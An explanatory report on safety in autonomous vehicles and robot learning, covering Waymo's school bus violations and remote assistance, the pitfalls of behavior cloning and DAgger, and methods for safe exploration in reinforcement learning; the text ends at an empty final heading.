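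NHTSA opened its first evaluation of Waymo's behavior around school buses in October 2025, after an incident in Atlanta. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations. According to NHTSA's message to Waymo, the district asked the company to stop driving at times when students were getting on and off buses (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five of the violations came after Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

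Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The human agent in Austin gave the wrong answer eight weeks after the fix. A software update can't correct a human agent's mistake, but it can change how often a car asks and what the car does after a "No".

The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from March 25, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents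 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The senator's office asked whether the agent had an American license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing wasn't the cause. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus had been stopped long enough for several vehicles to pass it.

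### Why people miss things

Psychologists have studied several kinds of human error that could affect remote assistance, though mostly in other jobs. One cause of error is long monitoring. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and tried to report each occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

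An operator who watches many delivery robots on a screen has a similar task. Waymo avoids much of this problem by having human agents respond to requests instead of watching cars, but the agents can still get tired. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks away from their desks.

A person who joins late may also understand the situation poorly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that people who had left navigation decisions to an automated system knew less about the situation than people who had made the decisions themselves, and were slower to decide once the system failed. A remote human agent knows even less at first because they have seen nothing of the trip before the request. Waymo says that an exchange typically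 lasts only seconds, and it judges agents on handling time as well as accuracy. An agent under time pressure may skip earlier video that would answer the question.

Taking physical control requires even more time. Eriksson and Stanton (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These drivers were already behind the wheel, so a company can't count on a distant operator to take over in time to prevent a crash. Advice-only systems don't rely on operators for this. Tesla's operators can take over only at very low speed, which gives them more time to understand the scene.

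Habit may be the hardest cause to detect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening baggage. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

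Remote agents may face similar odds. If only one in 100 questions about a possible school bus involved active signals, an agent who always answered "No" would be right 99 percent of the time but miss every bus with active signals. An agent who confirmed every request to cross at a dark traffic light could also be right most of the time but would be wrong whenever the car should not cross. A company that tracks only overall accuracy would not notice this pattern. It could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' regular work, include many more active school buses than they normally see, and score those scenes separately. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, and Zoox says it regularly tests its staff.

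### Do the companies' answers hold up?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles won't follow dangerous advice. That is plausible when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's example. In Austin, however, the car requested help because it was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it could have rejected the "No" only by relying on its own uncertain reading that they were. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles much more easily than it can check an agent's answer about what a flashing light means.

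Engineers could give the car's own evidence more weight. If the software estimates a 60 percent chance that the signals are active before it asks a human agent, a single "No" shouldn't lower that chance to zero, because agents are sometimes wrong. Suppose agents wrongly answer "No" for 5 percent of the buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 95 percent of the others. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 7 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.41), which is far too high for the car to drive past children.

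Waymo also says in its letter that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a human agent answers. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but the remaining requests can still be more than the staff can handle. If the cars resolve 90 percent, a rise from 1,000 to 20,000 requests increases the number that need a person from 100 to 2,000. The share that the cars resolve may also fall when requests rise, because the cars are facing unusual conditions. The 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported are evidence that the cars failed to resolve many requests in time, because California's regulator counts a stop in that statistic only if the vehicle can't proceed without outside help.

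The companies also point to their crash records. In its letter, Waymo reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company has more recently claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes. This is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars prevents injuries on average. Human drivers also did poorly in Austin, where five other vehicles passed the same bus.

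But a crash rate doesn't count the harm in these two cases. A patient can die without any crash because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and a car that passes a school bus adds to the crash statistics only if it hits someone. The rate is also an average over millions of mostly routine miles, so it can stay low even if the system fails on the one evening a whole city loses power. Cars that rely on the same 70 people can all stop at once to wait for them, which human drivers don't do.

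### Ways to depend less on a quick, correct answer

The simplest improvement is to ask fewer unnecessary questions. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the load on human staff when it is highest, but it also removes a check, so it makes sense only if the cars cross safely without one. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but a human agent had confirmed some of them in advance. A company can also avoid the situations that cause trouble, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway trips in November 2026.

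For the most dangerous questions, a company could require a second opinion. Suppose an agent wrongly answers "No" for one in 100 school buses with active signals. If two agents have to agree and their errors are independent, the car gets the wrong answer for one in 10,000. But if half of the errors come from bad images that would mislead anyone, the rate falls only to about one in 200. The second agent should therefore see a different camera angle or a longer recording. To save time, the system could request a second opinion only after a "No", since a wrong "Yes" just keeps the car waiting. Agents also need an "I can't tell" option so that they don't have to guess.

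Staffing has to allow for blackouts, floods and big events, which affect many cars at once. Employing enough human agents for the worst evening of the year would leave most of them idle on other days. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Waymo has told San Francisco that it now sorts problems by priority and keeps a line open for large emergencies. But SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity.

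Lawmakers are starting to set their own requirements. A new California rule penalizes companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Texas will require emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). A bill in Washington, DC, would let the city regulate the ratio of remote operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

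More staff can't guarantee an answer, because the connection can also fail. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help. The car therefore needs a safe default for when no answer comes. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway, and Zoox's robotaxis can pull over by themselves. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. In his view, if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, the industry arguably shouldn't classify it as highly automated.

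In front of a school bus, the car should stay where it is until the stop arms fold back, whatever a human agent says, since the delay is usually short. At a dark intersection, waiting blocked the road, so the car could ask earlier, while it still has room to pull over. To get an answer that takes 10 seconds, a car going 30 kilometers an hour would have to ask about 80 meters before the intersection. With the 2.7-minute wait from the example above, it would have to ask 1.4 kilometers ahead, so asking early can't make up for a serious backlog. The car would then need to be able to cross as it would at a four-way stop, turn onto a quieter street or park at the curb, all without help.

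## What can an agent learn by copying people, and where does copying fail?

When no operator answers in time, an agent can still use what people did earlier in similar situations. In the simplest method, *behavior cloning*, engineers record a person doing the task and split the recording into pairs, each with an observation and the action the person took next. At a street crossing, one pair might be a camera image of an empty road and the command to roll forward at walking speed. The engineers then train a policy to predict the action from the observation, much as they would train an image classifier to predict "cat" from a photograph.

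A policy that learns by copying people needs no reward and no trial and error. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that for tasks such as grasping, showing the right behavior is often easier than designing a reward that produces it. However, a policy can predict recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail once it controls a robot.

### Steering the robot or watching a person

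People often demonstrate a task to a robot by steering it remotely. The recording contains the exact commands, and the robot's body can perform every recorded movement, but collecting such recordings is slow and expensive. Videos of people doing housework are much easier to get, but they contain no commands. A robot that learns from such videos has to infer the person's movements from the images, convert them from the camera's viewpoint to its own, and adapt them to a body with different arms and hands.

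*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without that last step. A wheeled robot watched a person do seven household tasks, such as putting food in an oven. When it repeated the person's movements directly, it failed all five attempts at every task. In one task, it could not lower a saucepan into the sink using the person's grip because its arm would have hit the edge.

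Video works better for skills that depend less on the body. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's humanoid robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only first-person videos of people. A delivery robot could probably learn from pedestrians which part of the sidewalk to use.

### One mistake leads to another

A cloned policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator reached. Suppose a delivery robot drifts 10 centimeters toward the curb. A skilled driver rarely drifts that far, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. The robot's next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it even closer to the curb. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

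Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy makes a mistake in the situations the demonstrator reaches, let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost at most 1. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils the rest of the run. That mistake could happen on any of the *T* steps, with a chance of about ε on each, and it can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected extra cost is at most *T* × ε × *T*, or *T*²ε. If mistakes had no aftereffects, the extra cost would be at most *T*ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the *T*²ε bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and point to problems where the cost does grow with the square of *T*.

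With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, *T*ε is 1 and *T*²ε is 100. The task has only 100 steps, so the *T*²ε bound doesn't rule out getting every step wrong. By direct calculation, the robot has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake, and if it never recovers from the first, it spoils about 37 steps on average. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, where a second mistake can cancel the first, the average is about 29, which is still far worse than 1.

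The square of the task length matters most when mistakes are rare. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 4 for a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

### Labeling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to give the policy examples of the situations that its own mistakes lead to:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
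2. The robot runs this policy and records the situations it reaches.
3. The person labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the first policy drifts toward the curb, the person labels those images "steer left", and the next policy has examples of how to return.

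With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* might be 3, and the extra cost in the example above would be at most about 3 instead of 100. However, ε now measures mistakes in the situations the learner reaches, where the expert's action may be harder to predict, so ε may be higher than 0.01.

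If one wrong action can spoil the whole run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again *T*²ε. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest where a mistake is irreversible, such as when a robot falls into a canal and an expert's label can't get it out.

Collecting the labels can also cause accidents, because the robot has to reach bad situations before anyone can label them, and the first policies make the most mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where a crash damages nothing. They also let the expert choose some actions in early rounds, which should reduce mistakes on a real robot. But an engineer can't let a car drive toward a pedestrian to find out how a human driver would respond.

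### Why theorists disagree about how fast errors grow

Foster and colleagues found that behavior cloning can do much better than the *T*² bound suggests. They train the policy with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes it more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the action the person actually took. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most about

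*R* log|Π| / *n*

Here *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the engineers choose among, and *n* is the number of complete demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the shortfall with a million candidate policies and 1,400 demonstrations is about 1 percent of *R*, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

This is consistent with the earlier bound. Ross and colleagues start from a chance of error at each step, so a longer run has more opportunities to go wrong. Foster and colleagues show that training on complete demonstrations can limit the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the run. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* equals *T*, and the loss grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

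The result requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's and use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, a 100-step task could need 100 times as many demonstrations. Growth with the square of *T* can also return if the demonstrator's actions are partly random, as people's often are. Under the favorable conditions, no method that queries an expert can do better in general without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues still think such methods probably have practical advantages that current theory is too coarse to explain.

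A more serious difficulty is that a robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. A policy can copy a person's chess move exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly, so it departs slightly from the demonstrator at nearly every step. The outcome depends on whether these errors shrink or grow. An error of 1 millimeter that grows by 5 percent per step becomes about 13 centimeters after 100 steps.

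Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out on their own. In their proof, the recordings fit two possible systems, each with its own expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert well makes at least one of the systems unstable. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't copy the expert.

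An agent that copies people can reduce its drift from the demonstrated behavior in several ways. It can choose a short sequence of movements at once, a method called *action chunking*. It doesn't react to its own errors during the sequence, so a stable system has time to damp them. The agent can also use a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. In a simulation built to be difficult, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunking reduced the drift further. But applying no control at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself. Also, a robot that carries out a sequence without checking its surroundings can't react to a cyclist who appears halfway through.

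Even simple cloning avoids most of the growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Without such data, no method that learns only from recordings can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially in an unstable system, such as a robot that balances on two wheels.

| Result | Main conditions | Growth with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, in Ross and colleagues | Fixed error rate per step | Up to *T*² |
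| DAgger, in Ross and colleagues | Expert labels, recoverable mistakes | *T* |
| Cloning, in Foster and colleagues | Consistent demonstrator, same parameters at every step | None if total reward is capped, otherwise *T* |
| Cloning, in Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, simple policy, narrow data | Exponential in the worst case |

The last row doesn't apply to every robot. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and its loss didn't grow with the length of the task. Before relying on a cloned policy, engineers would need to find out whether their machine's small errors die out, because they can't determine this from a low error on recorded data.

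### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also learn to predict actions from something that doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings, a policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives the car, it fails to brake, because the light it is waiting for comes on only after it brakes. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the road ahead instead, such as a pedestrian in the way, and it drives well.

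More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two networks of identical design, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted the recorded actions better, so a test on more recordings from the same driver would have favored it. But when it drove the car, it went only about half as far as the other network (145 versus 269 in the study's units) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4 on average, though both counts varied widely).

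*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this error, the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. Suppose a demonstrator waits 30 seconds at a curb while the robot records ten actions a second. Of those 300 actions, the first 299 are "wait" and the last is "go". A policy that always repeats its last action would predict 99.7 percent of them correctly but would never cross the road.

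De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. Ten inputs, such as the pedestrian's position or the brake light, give 1,024 subsets. They then ask an expert about the situations where different subsets lead to different actions, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Alternatively, they run the policies based on different subsets and compare their rewards, which again means letting bad policies drive. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator looked to train the network to focus on relevant parts of the image. This would probably help with the brake light, since drivers watch the road, but where people look doesn't always show what they are thinking about.

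*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of problems a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. So far, each form has needed its own remedy or expensive questions to experts, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works on another. Some researchers attribute the errors to the change in the situations the policy faces once it takes control, rather than to its confusion about causes. The two explanations are compatible, since the brake light misleads the policy only after that change.

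### What demonstrations leave out

Good demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few near-accidents. If a near-collision happens once in 10,000 crossings, 1,000 recorded crossings have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Engineers may then remove some of the awkward moments that were recorded. *π0.5* (2025) kept only successful attempts below a certain length for the final stage of training a household robot. This removes clumsy examples but may also remove long attempts in which the operator recovered from a mistake.

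Some recoveries are easy to record on purpose. Engineers can push a robot slightly off its path in an empty parking lot and record how the operator brings it back, which also spreads the data, as Simchowitz and colleagues recommend. They can also train the policy on failed attempts if they label the mistakes and then instruct it to act as in the attempts without mistakes. They can't safely stage a cyclist appearing from behind a van, so the most dangerous situations tend to have the fewest examples.

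Recordings also usually leave out the reasons for an action. A pedestrian standing at a dark traffic light may be looking for a gap in traffic or waiting for a friend. Another may start to cross because a driver nodded or a police officer waved. If the robot's cameras miss the signal, the recording shows only a person stepping into the road in front of a car, and more recordings of the same kind would not show why.

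### Copying people who break the rules

A policy trained on ordinary behavior also learns to break the rules that people break. If 30 percent of pedestrians at a corner cross against the light, an accurate copy will do so 30 percent of the time. A policy that always takes the most common action will wait at that corner, but will cross against the light every time at a corner where most people do. A car that copied the surrounding traffic in Austin would have driven past the school bus, as most other drivers did.

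Engineers can delete violations from a self-driving car's training data or add a separate check that blocks illegal actions. Neither works for every rule, because a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. If engineers delete every such crossing, the car may wait behind the tree indefinitely, but if they keep all crossings, it may also cross the line to save time. They need to record why the driver crossed, or have the car ask a person before it breaks a traffic rule. Deleting violations or blocking them is better suited to the rule against passing a school bus with its stop arms extended, since an ordinary driver in a hurry has no good reason to break it.

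### How well copying works in new homes

Recent robots can copy people well enough to work in rooms they have never entered, though not reliably. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In three unfamiliar homes, robots using the model put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home and gave partial credit, so placing half the dishes scored about 50 percent.

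They also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the model trained in 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. The models improved more slowly at handling new kinds of objects than new examples of familiar kinds, and they handled new kinds significantly worse when the researchers left out the web data. General knowledge of objects therefore seems to help a robot apply a copied action to something it hasn't handled before.

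In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026, in Chinese). A model with the same task training but no pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behavior succeeded in 9 percent. These percentages aren't comparable with π0.5's partial scores because Figure's scoring was strict. In the tidying task, for example, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure (腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, also in Chinese).

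The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the model to tidy rooms, make beds and fold towels elsewhere. Others in the industry say the model doesn't really generalize, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The controlled comparison is good evidence that human data helped with unfamiliar rooms, but it doesn't show how the robot would handle an unfamiliar task.

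Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) provides some evidence on new tasks. It reports "first signs" that the model, the successor to π0.5, can recombine skills, for example to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also enabled a robot to fold laundry, although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so.

Smaller studies show how such policies still fail. *EasyMimic* (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up and place a pink toy duck. When trained only on robot demonstrations, the arm succeeded with a green duck in 50 percent of trials and with a pink cube in 20 percent. Adding human videos improved both results, but the arm still sometimes knocked objects over or put them too close to an edge. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026), the best model completed one unfamiliar recycling task 87 percent of the time. It succeeded at most 30 percent of the time on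 a task that involved searing meat, and sometimes tried to turn on the wrong burner. That mistake could start a fire in a real kitchen, but a success rate counts it the same as a harmless failure.

### Checking a copied movement before making it

Bahety and colleagues built SafeMimic to adapt a person's movements to a robot's body without letting the robot try movements indiscriminately. The system divides a single video of a person into short stages, such as reaching for a drawer and opening it, and proposes similar movements for each stage. Several networks then each estimate the chance that a movement will cause one kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. The researchers trained these networks in simulation because training them on a real robot would have required real failures.

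The robot carries out the movement with the lowest estimated risk. If every option seems too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries another way. After 50 such attempts, it goes back to the point where it grasped the object and tries a different grip. It solved the saucepan problem this way, by picking up the pan from above.

SafeMimic completed at least 40 percent of its attempts at each of the seven tasks, and every attempt at some tasks. Only 0.6 percent of its actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2 percent when it explored without the risk estimates and 13.4 percent when it copied the person directly. The estimates sometimes rejected safe movements, so direct copying worked better without them in a few stages. Adapting to a new task was also slow, taking about 15 minutes for each stage that involved handling an object.

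If unsafe actions occur independently, a rate of 0.6 percent gives a 45 percent chance of at least one in 100 actions. For a robot arm in a kitchen, most unsafe actions would probably be minor, such as pushing too hard on a drawer. SafeMimic can't reverse every mistake. It can close a drawer that it opened, but it can't undo dropping an object. Its networks also detect only the kinds of failure that the researchers listed in advance.

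### Copying as the cautious choice

Despite these problems, imitation has an important safety advantage. An agent that copies a careful operator has no reason to try an action just to see what happens. If it copied the operator perfectly, its risk of an accident would equal the operator's. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study how close a learner can get to this in a single run with no resets, when it can ask its demonstrator for help.

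Their learner starts with a list of possible demonstrators and updates how likely each one is whenever the real demonstrator acts. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most likely candidates gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one candidate would cross the road 70 percent of the time and wait 30 percent, while another would cross 40 percent of the time and wait 60 percent. The learner would cross 40 percent of the time, wait 30 percent and ask the remaining 30 percent. If the candidates agree completely, it doesn't ask.

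Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less and less often, and that its behavior approaches the demonstrator's. They also prove that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the learner in control, even if the learner doesn't know which events are dangerous. These results hold as long as the true demonstrator stays among the candidates the learner considers. The chance that it stays is at least 99 percent if the demonstrator starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and the learner's cutoff, α, is one in 100,000.

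The researchers tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quits for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner began with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

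The proven bounds are far looser than this result. They limit the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for the travel agent that limit is about 10^50 if all the candidates start with equal weight, which is too large to be useful over 32,768 steps. The bound on bad events also shrinks slowly, since making an event a million times rarer for the demonstrator lowers the learner's limit by a much smaller factor. The list of candidates must also include the real demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person.

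The guarantee on bad events also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. This is reasonable when an operator and a policy take turns controlling the same delivery robot, since drivers see the same machine either way. It can fail when the robot copies pedestrians, because drivers may respond differently to a small robot than to a person.

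## How far can trial and error be made safe on a physical machine?

Recordings of pedestrians can't show a delivery robot how drivers respond to a small robot. To find out, someone has to put one on the road. Reinforcement learning uses such trials to improve the robot's policy, but it usually needs many of them, and some will fail. On a physical machine, engineers have to decide beforehand which failures they can accept and how to prevent the others.

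### Why the agent has to try things

In each round of reinforcement learning, the agent observes its state, acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes actions that earned more reward more likely. Most algorithms also train a *value function*, which predicts the total reward that will follow from an action. The algorithm can use this prediction to evaluate an early move in a long task, such as a turn onto a quieter street during a delivery, before the task is over.

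Suppose a robot knows a ten-minute route and has never tried another that takes seven. If it always takes the route with the best record, it will never discover the faster one. A simple remedy is to make 5 percent of its decisions at random. This does little harm when the robot chooses between two quiet streets once an hour. But a policy that controls the wheels may make ten decisions a second, so it would make a random movement about every two seconds, even in the middle of a road. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls large-scale random exploration in the physical world "generally impractical", citing slow trials, costly resets, wear and safety risks.

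Better exploration can't remove all the danger, because in cases like the Heaven or Hell problem the agent has no information to tell the fatal action from the good one. Each protection below therefore relies on knowledge people supply in advance, a person standing by, or some early failures.

### What a crash-free record proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This drops to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

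A robot that has made 300 safe crossings could still have a failure rate of 1 percent. If it crosses 20 roads a day, that rate would cause an accident every five days. To show that a vehicle crashes less than once per million miles, a company needs about three million miles without a crash. Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week and could cover that distance in 11 days. The delivery robots in Seoul travel 7,000 kilometers a month and would need about 57 years. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million miles.

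The calculation is also valid only if the policy and the conditions stay the same. A learning agent changes its policy, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the updated policy. Three million miles on dry roads provide little evidence about driving on ice.

### Learning to undo

One way to limit the damage is to let the agent explore only states it can return from. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one that does the task and one that returns everything to its starting state. Before the agent takes an action proposed by the task policy, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the reset policy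 takes over.

The researchers tested the method in simulation. In a small grid world with squares that the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening the training. An arm that pushed a puck learned its task with half as many manual resets as usual, though somewhat more slowly. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and earned a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

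Engineers have to specify what a successful reset looks like, and it must be possible to get back from at least one state in which the task is done. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

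An agent can also estimate reversibility from the order of events, a method introduced in *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021). A network receives two observations from a recording in shuffled order and learns to predict which came first. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always on the table first and in pieces on the floor afterwards, so the network can predict the order with certainty. A ball bounces back up, so either order is about equally likely. If the network predicts the order with very high confidence, the agent treats the step between the two states as irreversible.

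The agent can then either be penalized for irreversible actions or refuse to take them. In Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, refusal let even an agent that otherwise moved at random keep the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. But the network first has to learn to recognize irreversible actions, which presumably requires recordings of falling poles.

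Refusing every irreversible action can also make a task impossible. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require at least one irreversible push. The agent with the penalty solved virtually all levels because it could still make such a push when the benefit was large enough. The network can misjudge actions that take a long time to undo. In one case, freeing a box from against a wall took 17 actions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing events only within a fixed time window and for using the same threshold everywhere.

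*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns from people which states are irreversible and calls for help when a classifier predicts that it has entered one. A person then resets the scene and labels the recording. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state in the recording is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first one. They do this by labeling the middle state, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first irreversible state, and so on. A recording of 25,000 steps needs only about 15 labels. The labels train both the classifier and the value function, which then gives a very low value to actions that lead to irreversible states.

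In simulation, the agent needed 80 resets for moving a mug on a table and 124 for inserting a peg, about one per 25,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that would be one reset about every 42 minutes. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. People would still have had to answer 1,021 questions for the mug and 2,083 for the peg, which is a lot of work.

After calling for help, the agent can move at random for a while to collect more examples of irreversible states. This clearly improved learning in a simulated maze, but it would be risky on a real robot. A robot stuck on a road, for example, should keep still. Xie and colleagues count a state as irreversible if the agent can't get out of it without help, even if a person could fix it in seconds. Their method reduces how often the agent enters these states, but the agent has to enter some of them before it can learn to avoid them.

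Reversibility is also different from safety. A delivery robot that rolls into the road and returns to the curb has undone its action, even if a driver had to swerve. Handing over someone's dinner is harmless, but the robot can't undo it.

### Limits that hold on average

In *constrained* reinforcement learning, engineers measure harm separately from reward. Each action has a reward and a cost, which measures harm, and the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that causes one collision in every hundred trips is acceptable. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could average ten collisions a day without exceeding the limit.

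Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this, because the algorithm has to estimate the collision rate from experience, and a record without collisions doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep the cost near its limit throughout training, not just at the end. Their method changes the policy only slightly at each update, so that data from the old policy remain a good guide to the new one. They prove that the expected cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most

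√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the permitted size of the update, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later costs count. ε is the most that the new policy's choice in any one state changes the expected cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is only 0.001, the expected cost could exceed the limit by 1.4, which is 140 times the limit of 0.01 in the example. This is a worst case, and the method generally kept to its limits on simulated walking robots, but the bound is too loose to assure the safety of people near a physical machine.

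Engineers must know how to measure harm, and the agent usually learns which actions are harmful by taking some of them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many reinforcement learning methods commit significant safety violations during training, particularly when exploring new states or actions.

### Starting from something safe

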